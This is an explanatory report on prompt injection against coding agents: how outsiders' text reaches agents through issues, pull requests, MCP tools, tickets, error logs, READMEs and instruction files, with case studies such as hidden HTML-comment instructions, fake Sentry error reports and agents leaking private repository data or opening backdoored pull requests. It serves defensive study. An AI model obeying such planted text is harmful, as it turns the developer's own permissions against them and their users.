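# Prompt injection through repository content and issue text: why agent designers plan for it to succeed

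## What prompt injection is and why coding agents are exposed to it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker puts instructions in text the model will read, and the model follows them even though they came from neither the software's operator nor its user. Coding agents, which read and change software projects on a developer's behalf, are unusually exposed because strangers can write in many of the places these agents read from, and the agents can run commands, edit code and post messages under the project's name.

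An agent is a language model that works towards a task by calling tools, such as reading a file or running a command. The model only produces text. Ordinary software called the harness assembles the model's input, runs the tool calls the model requests and enforces permissions. In Anthropic's coding product, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness.

### Where coding agents work

A repository is a project's folder, containing all its files and the revision history of each, according to UVic Libraries' *Glossary*. A developer who starts a coding agent in that folder gives it broad access. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can use the project's files, the recent history of changes and any command the developer could run in the terminal. It also loads CLAUDE.md, a file of the project's standing instructions for the agent.

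Code-hosting platforms such as GitHub let people store code and discuss it. Users file issues on a project to give feedback, report bugs or organise tasks, according to GitHub's *About repositories*. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, with a description by whoever proposes it. Outsiders can usually submit both to public projects.

Agents now do part of the work that follows, and Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, sort them by role. Triage agents label, rank and deduplicate new issues. Review agents comment on pull requests and may approve them. Coding agents read issues, pull requests and files to write a change. The remaining class runs inside an automated workflow, a job that the platform starts when something happens in a repository, such as a new issue being opened, so nobody on the project has to start it. The workflow gives the agent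 a command line and often an access token, a credential that lets a program act on the repository.

A project's maintainers write its README, the introductory file that visitors' agents read. Anyone with an account can write issues and pull requests, and the maintainers' own agents read those. A stranger with no rights in the project can thus send text to a program that has them. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone without authority induces it to misuse its own. Nakibly and Babo found a case from July 2026 on the project page of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The issue looked like a routine bug report, but its raw text also contained a request, invisible on the web page, for the project's duplicate-finding agent to expose the workflow's access token.

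### One step of an agent

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI. Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in the README. The harness first gathers a description of the sandbox (the enforced boundary on what the agent's shell commands can reach), any extra instructions from the user's settings, guidance from several other sources, and a note of the current folder. The user's request comes last. OpenAI's server puts a system message, the list of available tools and the general instructions for the model before these items and turns everything into one sequence. That sequence is the context, meaning all the text the model receives at one step, whoever wrote it.

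The model then proposes an action, which in Bolin's example is a shell command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the sequence and sends the longer sequence back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. A single user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

After that first call, the text of the README is in the same sequence as the operator's instructions and the user's request, and it stays there. Each new sequence begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a passage the agent fetched at its third call is still in the context at its thirtieth, unless the harness has condensed the conversation into a summary.

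The user also doesn't necessarily choose what the agent reads. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude Code to fix failing tests. It might run the tests, read the error output, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. The model picks the files as it works, and any of them could contain text by someone the user has never heard of.

### Why a label does not bind a model

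The harness marks where text came from. In Codex, every item of the initial input has one of four roles, listed here from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user and assistant. Tool output comes back as its own type of item. Bolin writes that a role indicates "how much weight the associated content should have". The label becomes part of the model's input, and the model has to infer from it how to treat the text that follows.

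*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces these labels to a formatting habit. Early users wrote speakers' names into their prompts so that a model would answer a question instead of continuing it. Developers later replaced the names with tags that the software inserts, and trained models to treat user text as commands and tool text as information. The training has an effect, but the tags compete with other cues, above all how the text sounds.

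To measure the competition between a role tag and the text inside it, Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Only the tag differed between classes. They then re-tagged real user messages from 200 conversations as tool output. If the tag had governed the model's internal representation, the classifier would have identified the messages as tool text. Instead, across four open models of about 20 to 120 billion parameters, it put the share for "user" at 76 to 88 per cent and the share for "tool" at no more than 20 per cent. This is evidence about how a model represents text, not about what it then does, and the experiment did not include larger models. Still, the results make it hard to treat a tool-output tag as a security boundary.

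A permission check works differently because it runs outside the model. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, when Claude requests a tool, the harness, Claude Code, checks the call before running it. It checks the rules that forbid actions first, then those that require a person's approval, then those that allow actions, and applies the first match. Anthropic states that these rules are enforced by the harness, "not by the model". Instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md affect what Claude attempts but don't change the rules, so persuasive text in the context cannot make the harness run a call that a rule forbids.

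The check may miss a forbidden command when the model invokes the same program in another form, so Anthropic advises using a sandbox where a restriction must hold. A more fundamental limit is that the check does not establish what prompted an action. If an agent is allowed to post comments on issues, the check also allows a comment that a stranger's text led the agent to write.

### From translated sentences to planted text

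A Twitter user used the term "prompt-injection attack" in May 2022, and the software developer Simon Willison independently proposed the name that September and popularized it. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) discussed examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, to translate a sentence that contained an instruction to output something else, and the model followed that instruction. It did so again after he warned it in the prompt that the text might contain such tricks. Willison saw a general flaw in the way developers were building products. They joined their own fixed instructions to whatever a user typed, and the model received one undivided string. He chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on database queries.

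Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that he had "no idea how to reliably beat" it. The security company Preamble had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, as it disclosed that September in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022).

*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) followed within two months and studied two attacks on GPT-3: goal hijacking, in which the attacker replaces the application's task with another, and prompt leaking, in which the attacker extracts the application's instructions. Simple handwritten inputs were enough for both, so an attacker needed little skill.

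In all of this work, the attacker was the person typing into the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *Not what you've signed up for* and introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's instructions arrive in material that the model reads during its task. The attacker doesn't need access to the application and can harm an innocent user just by writing something the application is likely to retrieve.

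Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the web page a user had open, and it acted on text in the page that the user could not see. They noted that attacks could also come through code repositories, when a completion tool reads imported code. Their central comparison was between a model processing outside text and a computer executing arbitrary code. They also warned that greater autonomy would increase the danger. The tools of early 2023 mostly answered questions and suggested code, whereas a present-day coding agent can run tests, commit changes and hold the access token.

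### Jailbreaking and malicious code

Willison (2024) objected to the common practice of using "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably, and *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves his wording. Jailbreaking is an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into a model, typically by a user who wants an answer that the developer has trained it to withhold. Prompt injection targets an application, and on Willison's definition an attack counts as prompt injection only if it depends on joining trusted and untrusted text. Usage remains unsettled. As Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out, two widely used catalogues of security risks, from OWASP and MITRE, class jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection.

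The narrower sense is the useful one for coding agents because the agent's user is on the defending side and the injected request may be innocuous in itself. Agents routinely change labels, post files and approve pull requests for people entitled to ask. A model could refuse every dangerous question from a user and still carry out such a request for someone not entitled to make it.

Ordinary malicious code, such as a booby-trapped software package, does its damage when a computer executes it and needs no model to do so. Injected instructions can sit in prose or in a code comment that is never executed, and they have no effect until a model reads them. Even then, the same text may sway one model and fail with another. An agent that follows injected text may, however, go on to run a malicious program or write one into the project.

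### What "expected" can mean

Designers who say that successful prompt injection should be expected may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not support the others.

The mildest claim is that hostile text will arrive. Whether it does depends on attackers and on the project. Nakibly and Babo searched roughly 143 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub for text hidden from human readers and found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. At that average rate, a project that receives a thousand items a year would get one attack about every 3,300 years. But attackers do not pick projects at random, more than half of these attacks targeted maintainers' own agents, and the count leaves out attacks written in plain view. The likelihood is different again for an agent that reads only what a few colleagues have written.

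A further claim is that models will obey some of the hostile text that reaches them. Better training could in principle make this false, even if attacks continued.

Another claim is that the system must remain acceptable even when the model obeys an injected instruction. This is a design requirement, so a designer can accept it while believing that attacks are rare and that the model resists most of them. Whether planning for a misled agent is worth the effort also depends on how much harm a single successful attack could do. An agent that can only suggest labels for issues needs less planning than one that can publish a release.

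Designers have three competing views on how to handle prompt injection. Some assume it will succeed and restrict what a misled agent can reach or change. Others want to train the model to refuse instructions planted in the material it reads. Still others want to control whose text counts as an instruction by using provenance, the record of who wrote a piece of text and how it arrived.

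## How text from files, issues, logs and comments reaches an agent

Text reaches a coding agent in two ways. Software can put it in the context before the model acts, as when a workflow copies a new issue into the prompt or the harness loads an instruction file. The model can also request text during a task by calling a tool. Text from outsiders can arrive by at least seven routes, and the agent's authority when it reads the text depends on the route.

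| Route | Who can write the text | What makes the agent read it | What authority the agent has | Would a person see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue or pull request in a workflow's prompt | On most public projects, anyone with an account | The workflow copies it in when someone opens the item | The workflow's token and tools, which may allow changes to the repository | The visible part, perhaps after the agent has acted |
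| Comments fetched on demand | Anyone who can comment | The model calls a tool while working on the user's request | The user's credentials, often across several projects | The visible part, if they open the thread |
| Work tickets | Colleagues, and customers where the tracker accepts support requests | A user asks for a summary or a fix | An employee's account | The visible part, if they open the ticket |
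| Logs and error reports | Anyone who can send an event or a web request that the service records | A user asks the agent to investigate errors or alerts | The developer's machine, and sometimes the settings of live services | Rarely, since few people read logs line by line |
| Source comments, READMEs and dependency documentation | Contributors, maintainers and the authors of dependencies | The model opens the file during a task | The developer's files and commands, within the permission rules and any sandbox | Yes, if they open the file and view its source |
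| Instruction files | The repository's owner, anyone whose change the project accepts, and sometimes the agent | The harness loads them at the start | The same, with the text presented as guidance | Yes, but nobody has to open the file |
| Setup steps | The repository's owner and whoever controls what the steps download | A user asks the agent to get the project running | Commands on the developer's machine | The steps, but often not what they download |

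### Hidden text

People write issues, comments and READMEs on GitHub in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links, and GitHub converts this source into the page visitors see. Some of the source may not appear on the page, most commonly HTML comments, which browsers don't display. Most agents receive the source, so they can read text in an issue that a maintainer checking the same issue on the website doesn't see.

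Nakibly and Babo list three other ways to hide text: invisible Unicode characters, mathematical notation coloured to match the page background, and style rules that hide a passage. GitHub strips the style rules, but some package registries, documentation sites and editor previews apply them. A README passage can therefore be visible on GitHub but hidden from a developer who reads the file elsewhere.

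Most hidden text is harmless. Nakibly and Babo found some in 3.4 per cent of the issues, pull requests and comments they examined, after filtering out the markers that common tools leave behind. Most of what remained was notes to human editors, commented-out text and more tooling markers. Projects also supply templates for new issues, and hidden text in a template stays in the source when somebody submits the form. If the researchers hadn't compared their findings against those templates, they would have wrongly named the person who filed the item as the source of 60 per cent of the findings their classifier had confirmed. So knowing which account posted an issue doesn't establish who wrote every line of it.

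An attacker doesn't need to hide malicious instructions if the agent reads them before a person does, or if no person will read them.

### Issues and pull requests in a workflow's prompt

The most direct route is a workflow that starts when someone opens an issue and copies the issue's title and body into the model's prompt. The text gets there automatically, without the model fetching it or anyone on the project choosing to include it. By filing the issue, the attacker also chooses when the agent runs.

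Microsoft described a case in a fork (a separate copy) of a major open-source documentation project. The fork's workflow handed every new issue to an agent that could search the repository, read its files and open a pull request. An outside actor filed an issue with instructions in an HTML comment, apparently to get malicious code into the project. Microsoft believes the actor was testing which attempts worked on the fork before exploiting or disclosing them. The issue gave the outsider a way to make the project's own agent write and submit a change, although a careful reviewer could still have stopped it before anyone merged it into the main code.

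On a public project, the workflow file is usually public too, so an attacker can look up which agent will read the issue and which tools it has, and some do. About one in five of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found included the names of the target agent's real tools or output fields.

### Comments fetched through the Model Context Protocol

A developer's own agent normally requests the discussion threads it reads. Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside services. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent a set of tools for one service, such as "read this pull request" or "search the tickets". The harness puts the tool descriptions in the context. When the model calls a tool, the harness passes the call to the server, which fetches the material, typically with the user's credentials. The harness then adds the result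 to the context.

TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* explains that tools are "model-controlled" under the MCP specification, meaning that the model can find and call them by itself, depending on what is in its context. A harness may still ask the user to approve a call. If it doesn't, a general question about a bug can lead the model to read a thread that the user has never opened. One public issue can then lead an agent to access private repositories, as Invariant Labs showed in a May 2025 demonstration recorded in sammorrowdrums's *MCP Vulnerability Catalog*.

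Tool descriptions are also text that somebody wrote. TechRepublic describes a Microsoft example in which the operator of a third-party server keeps a tool's visible name and summary but rewrites the description the model receives. A finance agent then attaches unpaid-invoice data to an otherwise ordinary call, and its user sees the task completed normally. A developer who connects a new server has to trust its operator as well as the people whose comments and tickets the server retrieves.

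### Work tickets and the Azure DevOps finding

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's platform for managing code, work tickets and software releases. According to Microsoft's *Sprint 258 Update*, an agent connected to the platform's MCP server can retrieve and edit tickets, view pull requests, and search tickets, wikis and code. A single connection therefore lets the agent read text written by many people and act on it.

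*Invisible Ink* (2026), a post by the security company Secure.com, describes an attack that Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security, another security company, demonstrated on 21 July 2026. He put instructions in an HTML comment inside a pull request's description. The comment did not appear on the web page, but the API returned it word for word. When a user asked an agent to review the pull request, the agent approved it and started a release process in another project, where the attacker had no rights. It also read a confidential wiki page and pasted the contents into a comment on the attacker's pull request. Manifold reproduced the result with two agents, Copilot CLI and Claude Code.

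The reviewer's account had permission for every one of those actions. Reviewers are attractive targets because they are more senior and often have access to many projects, while a contributor may have access to only one.

Microsoft already had a partial defence called spotlighting, which surrounds untrusted text with markers so that the model can tell it from instructions. The server applied spotlighting to wiki pages and the output of release processes but not to pull request descriptions. Aviatrix, a cloud-security company, attributes the flaw to that gap. Closing it might well have stopped this attack, but the agent would still have had access across projects, and the markers work only if the model treats the text inside them as untrusted. Microsoft had acknowledged the report by 22 July but had not released a fix.

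Rosales's text arrived through a pull request, but the same server also delivers tickets. *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from Defra, the British environment ministry, warns that someone could hide instructions in a bug report or work item and that an agent might follow them, even deleting a repository.

Outsiders can plant instructions in tickets as well as public issues. Colleagues write most tickets, but many organisations let customers file support requests in the same tracker. Willison, in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, summarises a demonstration against the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes the Jira ticket tracker. An outsider submitted a support ticket containing instructions. An employee doing ordinary support work used an AI action that read the ticket, and the instructions ran with the employee's privileges. The outsider could then receive internal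 data in the ticket or have internal records altered.

### Logs and error reports

Strangers can write to an application's error log, though developers rarely think of it that way. For example, web applications run partly in visitors' browsers, which need a key to report crashes to Sentry, a popular error-tracking service. Sentry describes this key in its documentation as safe to publish because it permits sending reports but not reading them. That was reasonable while a false report could do little more than waste a developer's time.

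Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) describes an attack on agents that read error reports. The company, which sells security products for agents, called the attack "agentjacking". An attacker uses the public key to submit a false error whose text resembles Sentry's own advice on how to fix a problem. When a developer later asks an agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent retrieves the report through Sentry's MCP server, takes the advice as genuine and runs the attacker's code with the developer's privileges. The attacker can then access the developer's cloud keys, access tokens and private repository addresses. The attacker doesn't need to hide the text, because the developer has left reading the errors to the agent.

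Tenet found 2,388 organisations with keys that would accept such reports and saw more than 100 agents act on injected errors. The first number does not measure how many of those organisations let an agent read Sentry and run commands. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, gives a success rate of 85 per cent across products including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, but does not specify whether this is a share of attempts or of targets. The agents ran the code even when their prompts included instructions to ignore untrusted data.

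Sentry's response supports the claim that the route exists, but not the reported rate. Tenet reported the attack to the company on 3 June, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Sentry accepted that the problem was real but declined to fix the underlying cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Instead it added a filter for one specific string, which will do little against an attacker who uses different words. Still, it is hard to see how Sentry could verify that a crash was real when the service exists to accept reports from strangers' browsers.

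Tenet extended the work in August and presented it at the DEF CON security conference under the name "ghostjacking". *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (Coker, 2026) describes the version that uses Cloudflare's firewall. When the firewall blocks a suspicious web request, it copies the request word for word into a log. An analyst then asks an agent to review the blocked requests, and the agent reads the attacker's text as a finding. If the agent can also change the company's domain settings, it can redirect the company's web traffic and email to the attacker and report the problem as solved. The attack succeeded nine times out of ten against Claude Code in Cloudflare's recommended setup.

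Coker also reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are vulnerable. The supporting figures show only that 42 per cent of those companies run Cloudflare and 48 per cent run Datadog, a monitoring service with a similar weakness. A company is exposed in this way only if it also has an agent that reads the records and can act on them, so half is better read as an upper estimate than as a count of vulnerable firms.

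### Files in the repository

An outsider who wants to plant text in a project's files normally has to get a change accepted, but an agent that reviews a pull request may read the proposed files before anyone has accepted them. Outside text can also reach an agent through the packages a project depends on, which other people maintain. When a developer asks why a call to a library fails, a capable agent will look in the library's documentation and source code, including the comments, even if the developer has never opened those files.

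READMEs mostly put a repository's visitors at risk. A developer might ask an agent to connect an unfamiliar library to an existing program, and the agent will start by reading the library's README. Nakibly and Babo point out that an attack through the README requires a maintainer willing to harm the project's own users. Someone who has taken over a maintainer's account could also carry it out.

The harness loads instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, or AGENTS.md, which serves the same purpose for a number of other agents, at the start of a session, before the model has chosen to read anything. It presents them as guidance on how to work in the project, whereas a README arrives as tool output. The same sentence may therefore influence the model more if it is in an instruction file. Nakibly and Babo cite tests of poisoned rule files, the equivalent in AI code editors, with success rates of up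 to 84 per cent. Anyone who opens the file can read the visible part, but a developer who has just copied a repository has little reason to open it.

Someone who asks an agent to get a project running wants it to follow the project's setup instructions, so an attacker who can write those instructions doesn't have to divert the agent from its task. The steps may download material from elsewhere, so a person or scanner that inspects the repository may find nothing wrong with it. If a step fails, the agent may try the fix suggested in the error message, which is also text that somebody else wrote.

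Mozilla's 0DIN, a programme that rewards people for finding security flaws in AI systems, showed with Claude Code that a repository that looked clean could expose a developer to a reverse shell and put credentials at risk (eWeek, *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*, 2026). A reverse shell is a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the developer's machine. A person who followed malicious setup steps by hand could suffer the same harm, but a developer using an agent may not look at the steps at all.

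### How text outlasts the issue that carried it

Closing a suspicious issue takes it off the default list of open issues, but programs can still retrieve its title, body and comments. An agent that looks for duplicates has good reason to search closed issues, because the project may have fixed the same bug before. Closing an issue also doesn't undo anything an agent did when the issue was opened.

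A maintainer can edit or delete the text, but an agent may already have copied it. Some harnesses let agents keep notes or memories for later sessions, and an agent with permission to edit files may be able to change the project's instruction file. If a misled agent saves a planted instruction there, the next session receives it as the project's own guidance, with no sign that a stranger wrote it. Tenet's August work also covered this possibility, and Coker reports that attackers could gain lasting access by leaving backdoors in an agent's memory, configuration and tools. Cleaning up after an injection therefore requires checking anything the agent wrote, in addition to the text it read.

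Nakibly and Babo found projects that use issue threads as a memory, with agents leaving one another hidden markers on GitHub to claim tasks, hand over work, record progress and pass on instructions. Anyone who can comment can write a marker that looks the same. In ten projects, some markers recorded that a change had approval or had bypassed a check, which is the kind of record an attacker would want to forge. An agent could guard against forgery by checking which account posted a marker, since the wording alone doesn't show whether it is genuine.

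Text can also lose its origin when one agent passes it to another. In the Sentry version of ghostjacking, Tenet's false report first reached Seer, Sentry's own AI system. Seer presented the attacker's false fix as its own conclusion, and a coding agent acted on it by running the malicious code. An instruction to distrust error reports from strangers might not have helped, because the coding agent received a diagnosis from Sentry.

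### One issue from filing to tool call

A hypothetical open-source library for reading calendar files uses an agent to label new issues and close duplicates. Someone with a new account files an issue describing a crash on leap days. The issue also contains an HTML comment meant to make the agent close an older, genuine report of a security flaw as a duplicate.

1. The platform accepts the issue after checking that the account may post on this project. The maintainers could restrict posting to established contributors, but they would lose bug reports from new users.
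2. The new issue starts the workflow. GitHub records how an issue's author is connected to the project, so the workflow could stop here for strangers or start an agent with fewer powers. Stopping would defeat much of the purpose of triage, since strangers file many of the issues that need it.
3. The workflow gives the agent its token and tools. The maintainers made this choice before the issue existed, so nothing in the issue can influence it. They could have supplied a tool that changes only the issue that started the run, and the older report would then have been out of reach.
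4. The harness assembles the context. It could remove text that does not appear on the web page and mark the rest as an outsider's. Removal would defeat this attempt, though the attacker could try again in plain view.
5. The model reads the issue and proposes two tool calls, one to label the new issue and one to close the old report. A well-trained model might have ignored the planted request. That would be an act of judgement by the model, however, and not a check that the software enforces.
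6. The harness compares both calls with its permission rules. Closing duplicates is part of the agent's job, so the calls pass. A narrower rule could require a maintainer's approval before the agent closes anything labelled as a security problem.
7. The platform checks the token, finds that it permits closing issues and closes the report. The project's history attributes the action to its own agent.

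The software could catch the attack in step 6 or 7 only if it could trace the request to close this report to the new account. The tool call doesn't include that information, because the model produced the call from the maintainers' instructions, the bug report and the hidden comment together.

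## The case for assuming that injection will succeed

Designers who assume that injection will succeed treat any text from an outsider as a possible takeover of the agent. Simon Willison, the best-known advocate of this view, argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that designers should assume anyone who gets text into the context has "complete control over what happens next", including the agent's tool calls. He does not claim that every attempt works. But models don't respond the same way every time, and an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways, so nobody can be confident that a defence will always hold. The designer should therefore work out what the agent could do for an attacker and decide whether that is tolerable.

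### Why databases can separate instructions from data

Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by customer name, and a careless developer builds the command by joining fixed SQL to whatever the visitor types in the name box. The database receives a single string and parses it to work out which parts are commands and which are values. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can change what the database does. This attack, called SQL injection, can let an attacker read or alter the entire database.

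Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the name belongs, and the database parses the command, which sets its structure. The program supplies the name separately, and the database compares it with the stored names without parsing it as SQL. If a visitor types a command, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds none. This defence doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so rewording the attack doesn't help.

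Willison chose the name "prompt injection" because the attack resembles SQL injection. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests a similar fix. He had noticed that many security professionals with web experience assumed the two problems were alike. He is technical director for platforms research at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, which published the article on 8 December 2025.

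A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next one. The tags that mark a passage as tool output are part of the same sequence, and no parsing stage fixes which text is a command. David C lists three current defences: detecting attacks, training models to put instructions above data, and marking the data. He thinks all three try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. He still recommends some of these techniques because they make attacks harder, but warns buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

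An equivalent of the empty slot would also be hard to use. A database can look up a name without understanding it, but an agent has to understand a bug report to label it. Bug reports also contain legitimate instructions that a developer may want the agent to follow, such as the steps that reproduce a crash. Even if the model could always identify which words came from the reporter, it would still have to judge which requests to act on.

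David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the harm it does. If a system's owners can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that the task may not suit a language model. He sees "a good chance", rather than a certainty, that no one will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, and his technical argument concerns current models.

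### How the official positions have moved

The NCSC had itself compared prompt injection to SQL injection in an earlier warning about building models such as ChatGPT into other services, which ThreatDown covered in *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*. David C keeps part of that comparison. Attacks on databases peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on SQL without protecting themselves, and it took a decade of breaches to bring in better defaults. He fears a similar wave as companies add language models to most of their applications, and doubts that a fix like parameterised queries will end this one.

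Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams aimed at people. The statement concerned Atlas, a browser whose agent can click and type on sites where the user is logged in. In one test, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

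OpenAI still considered training useful. It had built an automated attacker to find new injections and was training its browser agent to resist them, while also strengthening the safeguards around the model. It said it wanted users to be able to trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Even such a colleague can fall for a scam, yet companies still employ people. OpenAI's statement therefore supports the premise that some attacks will get through, but it doesn't settle whether to rely mainly on training or on restrictions.

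In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts the outgoing network requests an attacker could use to collect stolen data. Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation that the setting doesn't keep injections out of the material ChatGPT reads, and that they could still affect its answers. The setting is designed to limit data theft even when an injection has misled the model. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said it was "not meant for everyone" and recommended it to people at higher risk, since it removes some functions. Willison welcomed it, and inferred that ChatGPT's default settings did not protect robustly against a determined data thief.

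Willison revised his assessment of the models in June 2026, after some 6,000 emailed attempts had failed to extract a secret from one test assistant. He wrote that the laboratories' training appeared to make attacks much harder, but he still advised against any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

In August, Anthropic reported that an outside tester's 720 attempts had all failed against Claude Code's auto mode, in which a separate model checks actions before they run. Willison said he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that auto mode could catch a malicious software package whose setup advice looked routine. He had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security for 2026 and hoped to be proved wrong by the end of the year.

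### The argument in four steps

For coding agents, the case runs as follows.

1. Reading outsiders' text is part of the job. An agent that triages issues or reviews pull requests has to process what strangers write.
2. The model's separation of instructions from data is statistical. Training and markers change the odds that a model will obey planted text without making obedience impossible. Willison is suspicious of products that advertise catching 95 per cent of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. In September 2025 Willison applied the same judgement to 99 per cent, on the ground that an attacker will find the remaining 1 per cent.
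3. Attackers can retry. Someone whose issue has no effect can reword it and file another, or try the same text on a different project.
4. The agent holds real permissions. David C's measure of the possible harm is the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. That can be a lot: Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* found widespread misconfigurations in working projects, in repositories with more than 200,000 stars (users' bookmarks) between them. Wiz, a security company, also found a way to extract credentials from files that models didn't recognise as sensitive.

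If all four hold, an agent that can do damage will eventually follow instructions in somebody's text, so it makes sense to set the agent's permissions in advance to allow for that. Designers have the most control over the last step because they choose the permissions, and most of the resulting practical rules concern permissions.

Those who favour training mainly dispute the second. They need to show only that a model obeys planted text rarely enough for the task, not that it never does. How rare that has to be depends on how often attackers can try.

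### What repeated attempts do to a small success rate

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.5 per cent, a model resists 199 attempts in 200. The chance that it resists all of 100 attempts is 0.995^100, or about 61 per cent, so the attacker has about a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

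| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if p = 0.5% | Chance of at least one success if p = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 39% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 39% |

If a model resists injection ten times better, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That may well deter someone who writes each issue by hand, but it is less of an obstacle to someone who has automated the work.

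By the same formula, a test in which every injection fails does not rule out a low success rate. If the true rate were 0.4 per cent, 720 independent attempts would still all fail about one time in eighteen.

However, the attempts are probably not independent, and the resulting error can go either way. Suppose an attacker has one trick that never works against nine models in ten and works 5 per cent of the time against the tenth. The average success rate is still 0.5 per cent, but 100 attempts on a model picked at random have only about a 10 per cent chance of producing a success, because retrying is useless against the other nine. The formula therefore overstates the chance of success for an attacker who keeps sending much the same text.

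An attacker who learns from failure can do better than the formula predicts. OpenAI's automated attacker tests an injection in a simulator, uses the target agent's reasoning and actions to revise it, and repeats this several times before committing to a final version. OpenAI regards its access to the agent's private reasoning as an advantage over outsiders, but outsiders can copy a public project and its workflow and practise on the copy. Their first attempt on the real project may then be their thousandth overall, with a much higher chance of success than 0.5 per cent.

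Defenders can also learn from failed attempts. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine their attempts, and recommends logging enough to notice failed tool calls, which could reveal an attack early. A maintainer who spots one can block the account or switch off the workflow, preventing the later attempts included in the calculation. Logging doesn't help when attackers practice on a private copy, because the maintainer sees none of those failures.

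Outcomes are also linked across projects. Many projects run the same model with the same default workflow, so text that works on one may work on many others. A project's risk could stay low for months and then rise sharply when somebody finds such a text. The 39 per cent is therefore best taken as an illustration of how small rates accumulate, not as a forecast for any particular project, which may never receive 100 attempts.

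### The demonstrations that spread the view

Six public demonstrations between May 2025 and August 2026 showed that prompt injection attacks are possible. They do not show how often attacks happen or succeed, because researchers pick promising targets, revise their text until something works, and have little reason to publish failures. Most of these researchers also worked for companies that sell security products or services. The demonstrations are more useful as evidence of what a misled agent can do with the permissions people give it in practice.

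Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) describes an attack that used an issue planted in a public repository to reach private ones. The researchers set up a test account with public and private repositories and connected an agent to it through GitHub's MCP server. When the user asked the agent to look at the public project's open issues, it read the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a public pull request. The leak included the names of private projects, the user's plan to move abroad and the user's salary. The agent used Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. By default the application asked the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant noted that many users choose to allow them all.

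Willison cites this case as an example of his "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can read private data, takes in text that outsiders may have written, and can pass information to the outside. One MCP server supplied all three. Invariant considered the flaw architectural and argued that GitHub could not fix it through changes to the server alone.

That August GitHub (2025) made the server scan tool calls involving public repositories and block those containing exposed credentials. This blocks a common way of stealing access tokens, but GitHub acknowledged that it would not stop leaks of other data. The scan would probably have let Invariant's pull request through, because a salary and a plan to move abroad are not credentials.

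Also in August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits planted hidden instructions in a public issue and had a maintainer assign the issue to GitHub's Copilot coding agent. Copilot, which had permission to write and propose code, opened a pull request containing a backdoor, a concealed way for an outsider to run commands. Someone still had to accept the change before it could harm the project's users.

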